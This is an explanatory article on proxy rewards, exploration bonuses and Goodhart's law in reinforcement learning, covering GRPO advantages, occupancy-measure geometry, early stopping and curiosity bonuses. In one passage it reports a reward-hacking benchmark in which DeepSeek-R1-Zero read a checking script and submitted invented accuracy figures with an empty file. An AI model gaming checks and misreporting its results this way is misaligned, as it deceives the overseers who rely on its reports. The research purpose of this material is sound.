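# Proxy rewards and performance metrics in reinforcement-learning exploration, and the cost of stopping exploration early

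## Rewards, exploration bonuses and the metrics that control them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how things went. A learning algorithm then makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

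A reinforcement-learning agent has to explore by trying behaviour whose value it does not yet know. Random exploration often discovers too little, so developers commonly give the agent a temporary extra reward for exploring and use simple metrics to judge when it has explored enough. The extra reward and the metrics are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the real objective of an agent that does its task well. An agent can collect the extra reward while neglecting the task, and a developer who trusts a metric that looks good can end exploration before the agent has learned a better strategy.

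In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which runs the model's programs and returns the output or error message. They used about 17,000 olympiad-level problems, all with whole-number answers so that software could check them.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function that takes the current state and returns a probability for each possible action. Here the state is everything in the model's context so far (the problem, its own reasoning and the interpreter's output), an action is the next piece of text or code, and the function is the neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, from the prompt to the end. Because the policy returns probabilities, two rollouts on the same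 problem can differ. For example, one might do the algebra by hand while another writes a loop to check ten thousand cases.

The outcome reward scores only whether the rollout solved the task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, for example, how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero using fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the policy's average reward is its success rate, the share of rollouts that solve their task. This reward is easy to compute but carries very little information, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether the idea behind it was hopeless or one missing line away from working.

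A strategy that starts out badly may be dropped before it has had time to improve. Suppose a model solves half its problems by reasoning in plain text and only a fifth by writing code, because its programs keep crashing, but with practice it could solve four-fifths with code. Early comparisons favour text, so a model that only repeats what has worked writes less and less code and never gets the practice. Exploiting the best strategy known so far uses up attempts that could have revealed a better one, a tension usually called the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

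The numbers are invented, but Qin and colleagues observed much the same thing. Without a reward for using the interpreter, their model's programs failed because of simple errors (missing imports, undefined variables, bad indentation, unprinted results), and the model soon went back to reasoning in text. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only on answer accuracy stayed near one tool call per problem, while a model first trained with tool rewards made three to five, even after those rewards had ended.

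Outcome rewards can be enough when the agent has already seen examples of the useful behaviour. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) gave a model a calculator for Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They first showed the model worked examples of calculator use, then rewarded only the final answer. With the best of their algorithms, the model's success rate rose from 35.8% to 66.0%, and its tool use became more effective even though they did not reward it directly. An extra reward therefore seems most justified when the useful behaviour is initially rare or clumsy.

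### The group-relative advantage

To update a policy, a learning algorithm needs a baseline to compare each attempt's reward with, because a reward of 1 means little on a problem that every attempt solves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. GRPO therefore doesn't need a second neural network to predict an attempt's reward.

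The group-relative advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. With four attempts, two right and two wrong, the calculation is short:

- Each right attempt earns 1, and the other three earn 1, 0 and 0, an average of 1/3. Its advantage is +2/3.
- Each wrong attempt earns 0, and the other three earn 1, 1 and 0, an average of 2/3. Its advantage is −2/3.

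A positive advantage makes the actions in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Every action in the rollout gets the same advantage, so if a good program is followed by an arithmetic mistake that makes the advantage negative, the program becomes less likely too.

This is the leave-one-out version, which Xu and Wang call RLOO. Standard GRPO includes the attempt itself in the average it subtracts, which gives ±1/2 in the example. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, also 1/2, which gives ±1. For a group of G attempts, subtracting the whole-group average gives (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out figure, so only the size of the update differs, not its direction. Qin and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to problems on which the attempts scored nearly alike.

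If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) attributes this to tasks that are too easy or too hard, and to the policy's attempts becoming less varied. In one run, Xu and Wang discarded 60.7% of the groups because the attempts were all right or all wrong. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the all-wrong group as a critical difficulty. A new strategy would be worth most in that group, but a strategy that the policy never tries receives no advantage, positive or negative.

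The same arithmetic shows how code disappears in the invented example. Suppose a group contains one coding attempt with a 20% chance of success and three text attempts with a 50% chance each. The coding attempt has an expected advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and each text attempt has +0.1, so on average every such group makes code a little rarer.

### Adding an exploration bonus

An exploration bonus is extra reward for behaviour that the developers think will help discovery, whether or not the agent solves the task. It enters the total through a weight, which Qin and colleagues write as μ:

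**total reward = outcome reward + μ × exploration bonus**

Some bonuses reward reaching unfamiliar states. For agents with tools, the natural choice is a tool-call reward, which is given for using the interpreter or search engine. Qin and colleagues give 0.1 for each turn with a valid call, up to a maximum of 1. Their outcome reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and they add 0.1 for correct formatting. *AgentMath* (2025) rewards tool use only when the answer is right, giving 0.1 for using code at all plus 0.01 per call, up to a cap. This avoids rewarding useless programs, but it also gives nothing to a promising first try that fails.

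Suppose the four attempts from before also earn 0.1 per call, with μ at 1:

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Bonus | Total | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no code | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.67 | +0.40 |
| Right, two calls | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, six calls | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Wrong, no code | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.67 | −0.93 |

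With the bonus, the failed coding attempt counts only slightly against using code, and the successful one is reinforced more than the successful text-only answer. If all four answers in a group were wrong, the bonus would be the only difference between their rewards, and it would favour code.

The weight usually falls during training, since a bonus that helps early on later competes with the outcome reward. The exploration schedule is the rule that sets the weight at each point in training. Qin and colleagues lower μ from 1 to 0 over the first 200 training steps along half a cosine wave, so it is about 0.85 at step 50, 0.5 at step 100 and 0.15 at step 150.

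### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a former chief adviser to the Bank of England, recalls in a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the failures seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. This happened partly because financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset, according to an encyclopaedia quoted by McIntyre (2000).

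At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volume in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". Goodhart says he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation without deeper analysis. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*.

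Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people now apply Goodhart's law so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous, and they distinguish several failures that share the name. Karwowski and colleagues give it a narrower sense for reinforcement learning, where the reward function is itself often a proxy for what the designer wants. In their everyday analogy, exam scores normally go with understanding, but a student under enough pressure to score well may find that cheating works too. They define Goodharting as a pattern in which the proxy keeps rising under optimisation while the true objective rises at first and then falls. This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's own, because a correlation can collapse without the true objective getting worse. The fall in the true objective under Goodharting has a geometric explanation.

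### Three jobs for a proxy

The same number, such as the count of interpreter calls, can serve as a reward to maximise, a measure of how much an agent is exploring, or a trigger for ending exploration. How the number fails depends on which of these uses it is put to.

Rewarding the number of tool calls changes the agent's behaviour directly, because the algorithm strengthens whatever produces more calls, whether or not they are useful. When Qin and colleagues kept the tool-call reward at full strength, their model eventually made so many calls that it ran out of room to submit an answer, and accuracy dropped.

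Developers can track how often a model calls tools without rewarding it for doing so, which gives the model no incentive to inflate the count. In *PRIOR* (2026), the reward depends only on the final answer, and the researchers separately record a "tool initiation rate", the share of test examples in which the model runs a tool at least once. People can still misread a count of calls, since ten calls may be ten different ideas or one script run ten times. They can misread success rates too. One of Xu and Wang's algorithms raised the single-attempt success rate from 35.8% to 56.6%, while pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%. The model had mostly become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but a developer who saw only the single-attempt rate might think it had learned to solve many new ones.

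Under a performance-triggered schedule, the exploration bonus weakens or ends once a metric reaches a chosen level, such as a success rate of 60% or an average of four calls per rollout. This can happen too early, since the model may reach 60% on text reasoning alone, before it has learned to code well. The model can also reach the threshold by chance. If its true success rate is 55%, it will score 60% or more over a quarter of the time on a 50-problem test, but less than once in a thousand times on a 1,024-problem test. A metric that is too high at one measurement can be accurate at the next, but if the bonus has already ended, the model will make fewer of the coding attempts that might have exposed the mistake.

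As a remedy for Goodharting, Karwowski and colleagues propose halting training on a proxy before the true objective starts to fall, which is early stopping of optimisation. Stopping exploration early instead lets training continue but removes the push to try other strategies. This is premature if the agent has not yet tried a better strategy often enough to learn it.

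## Why optimising a proxy reward can lower the true objective

In Goodharting, the proxy and the true objective agree well enough for training to improve both at first, but further training makes the true objective worse, even though neither reward function has changed. Karwowski and colleagues attribute this reversal to the limits on what an agent can do. Early in training, the agent can usually do more of everything that the proxy rewards. Later it has to give up one kind of behaviour to get more of another, and a trade that raises the proxy can lower the true objective.

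### Policies as points and rewards as directions

The argument starts from a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a state s and an action a, it is:

**η(s, a) = the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ × the probability of being in s and taking a at step t**

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The occupancy measure assigns a policy one number for each state-action pair, so each policy corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per pair.

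A policy's expected reward is the sum of each entry in its occupancy measure times the reward for that action in that state. For example, suppose a task has a single decision, where reasoning in text earns 0.5 on average and writing code earns 0.2. A policy that picks text 70% of the time has the occupancy measure (0.7, 0.3) and an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. Because the sum is linear in the occupancy measure, expected reward has a constant slope across the space of occupancy measures, and the uphill direction is the same everywhere.

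An agent can't reach every point in this space, because no frequency can be negative and the agent can't be in a state more often than its starting position and earlier actions take it there. The reachable points form a convex polytope, which is a flat-sided shape without dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, and every other reachable point is a weighted average of corners. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions, so two states and two actions give a two-dimensional polygon even though the occupancy measure has four entries.

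Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between a proxy and the true reward by the angle between the directions in which each increases fastest. They first remove any part of either direction that points out of the polytope's plane, since no change of policy can go that way. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90°, a step in the proxy's direction from inside the polytope also raises the true reward.

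The last part of the explanation is steepest ascent, a path that always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow such a path. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a boundary, it has to turn and follow the boundary, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

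### A worked example

Suppose an agent divides six units of context between careful reasoning and tool calls. Each unit of reasoning uses three units of context, and each unit of tool calls uses two. If x is the units of reasoning and y the units of tool calls, the reachable region is x, y ≥ 0 and 3x + 2y ≤ 6, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3).

The proxy reward is x + y, which weights reasoning (x) and calls (y) equally. A call is worth only a fifth as much as reasoning, so the true reward is x + 0.2y. The angle between the directions of the two rewards is 33.7°.

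| Point | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Path meets the boundary (1.2, 1.2) | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| Highest proxy (0, 3) | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Highest true reward (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Steepest ascent first raises x and y equally, and both rewards rise until the context is full at (1.2, 1.2). After that, the agent can add calls only by cutting reasoning. Adding three units of calls requires removing two units of reasoning, which raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.4. Because this trade always raises the proxy, the ascent continues to (0, 3), where no reasoning is left and the true reward is back at its starting value of 0.6. The policy with the highest true reward is at (2, 0), the other end of the same edge.

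The turn's effect on the true reward depends on both the angle between the proxy and the boundary and the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Here the proxy points 11.3° away from the perpendicular to the edge. A true reward within 11.3° of the proxy could not fall along that edge, but one at 33.7° can. In a larger polytope the path meets many boundaries, and each turn brings it closer to a right angle with the proxy, so a smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward is enough to make the true reward fall. Goodharting therefore becomes more likely the longer optimisation continues.

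### When to stop

If a developer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the same geometry gives a rule for early stopping of optimisation:

**stop when the gain in proxy per unit of distance moved falls below sin(θ) × the length of the proxy**

Distance here means distance between occupancy measures, and the length of the proxy is the steepness of its slope, which is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 in the example. If the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy, and the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, then the true reward can be up to φ + θ away from the path. The true reward can fall along the path only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently, if cos φ is less than sin θ.

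In the triangle the threshold is sin(33.7°) × 1.41 = 0.78. On the first leg the proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the edge it gains only 0.28, so training stops at (1.2, 1.2) with a true reward of 1.44. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round. The version here follows the theorem and its corollary.)

The rule is deliberately pessimistic, because it stops as soon as any reward function within θ of the proxy would fall. Suppose calls had been the valuable part and the true reward had been 0.2x + y. That function is also 33.7° from the proxy, and moving on to (0, 3) would have raised it from 1.44 to 3.0. A developer who knows only the proxy and θ can't tell the two cases apart, and no point in the triangle has a better worst case than (1.2, 1.2). Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule picks the point on the training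 path with the best worst case, provided the proxy's rate of gain never increases along the path. They also give an objective whose maximum is the best worst-case policy in the whole polytope, even if the training path doesn't pass through it.

Overestimating θ only stops training sooner than necessary, but underestimating it can remove the protection completely. If θ were set at 10° in the triangle, the threshold would be 0.25, training would continue along the edge, and the true reward would drop to 0.6, as it would without the rule. For a reward learned from data, the amount of data gives some idea of θ. A developer who can occasionally measure the true reward, for example by paying experts, can estimate θ directly.

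Even a well-judged stop leaves the agent at 1.44 when 2.0 was possible. The paper's general bound on this shortfall is loose. With both rewards scaled to length one, it allows a loss of 2.78 in the triangle, where the actual loss is 0.55. A more useful idea, which Karwowski and colleagues work out in an appendix but do not test, is to improve the proxy instead of stopping. When the rate of gain falls below the threshold, the developer obtains a better estimate of the true reward and continues training with the improved proxy. They prove that this reaches the true optimum if the estimates can become as accurate as needed. In the triangle, learning that calls are worth little would turn the path towards (2, 0).

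### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated environments:

- Gridworld, a square grid of up to 14 by 14 cells
- Path, the same grid with one penalty-free route across it
- Cliff, a grid where the agent may slip over an edge
- RandomMDP, with up to 512 states and random transitions between them
- TreeMDP, where each action leads down a branch of a tree.

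In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at different angles to the true reward. They then increased the optimisation pressure in steps, from a nearly random policy towards the one that maximised the proxy. The drop is the peak true reward minus the final true reward, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. For the triangle, the true reward peaks at 0.72 and ends at 0.30, a drop of 0.42.

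Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop. That share depends heavily on which rewards and environments the experimenters sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often drops occur in practical training. The result still shows that Goodharting can occur without a specially contrived proxy. Wider angles were associated with larger drops (correlation 0.29) and earlier peaks. The number of states made no significant difference, so these results give no reason to expect the problem to fade in larger environments.

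Early stopping prevented every drop. It also gave up a good deal of true reward, on average between 10% and 44% depending on the environment:

| Environment | Mean true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% |
| TreeMDP | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Gridworld | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

Losses varied widely around the averages. In RandomMDP, a typical run lost almost no true reward while a minority lost a lot, and in every environment some runs finished with more true reward than full optimisation would have given. The loss tended to be small when the proxy was close to the true reward. Since most runs had no drop to prevent, stopping them early could only lose reward, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding Goodharting is essential.

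These experiments involved no exploration, because the algorithm computed its policies from a complete description of each environment. The same geometry applies to an agent that learns by trial and error, but that agent can also make the opposite error of stopping exploration before it has found the better corner.

### Whether a proxy can be safe

A stopping rule is needed only if raising the proxy can lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Otherwise the two functions are unhackable, though an unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward.

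The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

The robot has only eight possible policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. A learning agent can usually change its action probabilities by any small amount, which gives it infinitely many. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set of policies with some volume (one that contains an open set), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that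 depend only on the current state and action. The result still holds for only the policies that score well on the proxy, or only the nearly deterministic ones, because those sets have volume too.

In the triangle, starting from (0.5, 0.5), cutting x by 0.1 and raising y by 0.2 increases the proxy by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.06. A step like this always exists when the two rewards increase fastest in directions that aren't parallel.

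For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem slightly by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If the agent could choose only among the three corners of the triangle, 3x + 2y would be such a proxy. It gives (0, 0) a score of 0 and the other two corners a score of 6, so it never reverses the true ranking, but it can't distinguish the best corner from a poor one.

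The impossibility result shows that the proxy and the true reward can disagree somewhere in the space of policies, but training may never visit the policies where they do. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the starting point is the reference, the triangle example narrowly falls outside this definition, because the true reward is 0.6 at both the start and the end of the path.

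*Correlated Proxies* addresses this problem by penalising a policy as its occupancy measure moves away from the reference policy's. In every environment tested, this led to higher true reward than the more common penalty on changes in action probabilities. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against a worst-case reward, an approach closer to the one Karwowski and colleagues proposed.

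### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The polytope describes one way a proxy can fail when measurements have no noise and no one is trying to cheat. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail, and exploration can produce all of them.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a developer tries many exploration schedules and keeps the one with the highest success rate on a 50-problem test. The winner is probably both good and lucky. If the schedules' true success rates average 55% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the small test adds noise with a standard deviation of 7, a schedule that scores 69% has an expected true rate of only about 58%. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. In this simple form, it makes true gains smaller than measured gains but doesn't turn them into losses.

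In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the proxy was known to track the goal. Between zero and five interpreter calls, more calls may well mean more right answers. Far beyond that range, calls can crowd out the answer, as they did for Qin and colleagues' model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. The fall in the triangle most resembles this variant, because the proxy is a good guide until the path meets the boundary.

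Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the true objective, but optimising the proxy bypasses the reason for the correlation. For example, a model might tend to run code when it has a promising idea to check, so that running code predicts success only because good ideas lead to both. Rewarding the model for running code then makes it run code more often without producing more good ideas.

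Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to kill them. Similarly, an agent with a bonus for discovering new files could create files and then open them.

### From reward models to tool-using agents

Language models provided the first careful measurements of the rise and fall. Developers often train them against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Testing the result against real human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller proxies on its preferences, optimised a language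 model against the proxies and recorded the gold score. They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. These formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: **gold score = d × (α − β × d)**
- Reinforcement learning: **gold score = d × (α − β × log d)**

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the initial model. α sets the initial rate of gain, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as d grows. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches a peak gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced Goodharting.

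Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy can keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They also tried a KL penalty, which reduces the model's reward as it moves away from its starting point. In their setup, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

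Later work has extended these results without overturning the basic curve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the problem persists in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimising can be useless or harmful, depending on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that when such errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward under the KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so this result is mainly a warning about other sources of reward.

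*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an agent with limited enough capabilities can improve on current performance by maximising an imperfect proxy, but a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the same kind of proxy causes a catastrophe. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' Law.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so a developer should raise K only in line with log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.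 When the labels had no noise, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. Tool-using agents are capable enough to do so. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts in multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The shortcuts were of the kind that real test setups often contain, including files of precomputed answers and checking scripts that the agent could access.

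Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four task families. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the checking script, found that it never loaded the prediction model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file.

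Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their post-training, not only in the amount of reinforcement learning. It also isn't a case of Goodharting in the narrow sense. R1-Zero completed slightly more tasks correctly than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%), and the benchmark doesn't measure either model during training, so it can't show whether true performance peaked. Reinforcement learning doesn't make frequent exploits inevitable. Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained partly with reinforcement learning, used no shortcuts on the standard tasks and used them in 1.2% of runs on harder versions.

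When Thaman changed the environment by restricting file access and making the checks stricter, the average exploit rate across all the models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Repairing the proxy this way avoids the main drawback of early stopping, because the agent can keep improving at the task.

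## How bonuses for novelty and curiosity distort learning

In some tasks the real reward is so rare that an agent would almost never earn it by chance. A standard test is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys and opens doors while avoiding deadly obstacles. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that the game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. For tasks like this, the exploration bonus usually rewards whatever is new or surprising to the agent, and is added to the task reward (here, the game's points).

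A novelty or curiosity bonus that never fades can compete with the task reward so strongly that the highest-scoring policy doesn't do the task at all. But if the bonus fades too soon in some region, the agent has no incentive to return there and doesn't discover whatever lies beyond.

### What the bonuses measure

The simplest bonus counts visits:

**bonus = β / √n**

In the bonus β/√n, n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first try, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The count serves as a measure of uncertainty because the error in an average of n measurements shrinks as 1/√n, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimate of an action's value is least reliable. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) reports that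 early algorithms used this bonus to guarantee efficient learning.

Visit counts stop tracking uncertainty when states hardly ever repeat. If the state is the image on a screen, one moving object can make almost every state new. Almost every count is then 1, and the bonus is nearly the same everywhere. Some developers use pseudo-counts, where a statistical model lets similar images share a count. This helps only if the model treats images as similar when they are similar for the purposes of the task.

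A second kind of bonus rewards surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and its bonus is the size of the error:

**bonus = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²**

The prediction error stands in for how much the agent still has to learn about its environment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with this error as the only reward. They computed it on a compressed description of each image, because predicting raw pixels worked badly. The agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the type of compression, but did worse than random play in a few. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. These successes may be due as much to the games as to curiosity, since designers lay out games so that a curious player makes progress.

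Prediction error stops tracking what there is to learn when the outcome is random, or when the model is too limited to predict it. Random network distillation (RND) avoids both problems by giving the agent something else to predict:

**bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²**

The target f is a neural network with fixed random weights. The predictor f̂ is a second network that learns to copy the target's output on each observation x the agent encounters. The target's output for a given observation is always the same, so the predictor's error mainly reflects how unfamiliar the observation is. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues reached an average of 8,152 points with RND. The same training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), reached 2,497 without a bonus, and the average human score is 4,753.

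The RND bonus only loosely approximates a visit count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that how quickly the bonus shrinks with repeated visits depends on how the predictor learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the bonus is sensitive to the target's initial weights and disappears over time as the predictor generalises. A predictor that generalised perfectly would give no bonus even for states the agent had never seen. Burda and colleagues had tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros and found that its error on another digit fell only as they added examples of that digit, so under ordinary training the predictor did not generalise that far.

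Unfamiliar states also aren't necessarily useful. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states may stay unfamiliar because they are hard to reach.

### The noisy television

In the best-known failure of curiosity bonuses, an agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep earning the bonus by watching a television that shows random images, because no amount of experience makes the next image predictable. The problem has been known since 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021).

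In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues tested the television in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Before they added the television, agents without a bonus never found the reward, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added the television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently if training ran long enough.

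The bonus persists because even a perfect model's average surprise equals the entropy of the outcome, if surprise is defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A fair coin yields an average surprise of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per flip forever, and a television with 32 equally likely channels yields ln 32 ≈ 3.47. A predictable corridor yields less and less as the agent learns it, and eventually nothing, so the television becomes relatively more attractive as the agent learns about everything else.

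This can happen without a television. Burda and colleagues also tested a prediction-error bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, a standard way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, so the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next when it was at the boundary. It averaged 400 points, while PPO reached 2,497 with no bonus.

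RND removes the randomness of the transition, but images that are different every time remain unfamiliar. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) found that RND also performed much worse in a maze when noise could affect more of the agent's observations.

### How a permanent bonus changes the best policy

A bonus can distort learning without any noise. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor three steps from a goal worth 10, and the episode ends when it gets there. To encourage progress, the developer adds 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. The agent can now collect 1 on every other step by going to and fro. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25:

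| | Walk to the goal | Go to and fro forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 9.80 | 0 |
| Bonus of +1 per forward step | 2.97 | 50.25 |
| **Total** | **12.77** | **50.25** |

The agent has learned correctly, because going back and forth earns more combined reward than reaching the goal. A stronger learning algorithm would only find this out sooner. In the geometric picture from the previous section, the bonus has turned the reward's direction so far that a different corner of the polytope scores highest. Cutting the bonus to 0.2 per step would make reaching the goal slightly better again, but a developer can't work out that number without knowing how much the goal is worth and how the agent might loop.

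Randløv and Alstrøm encountered the same problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) describes the experiment in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward:

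**F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

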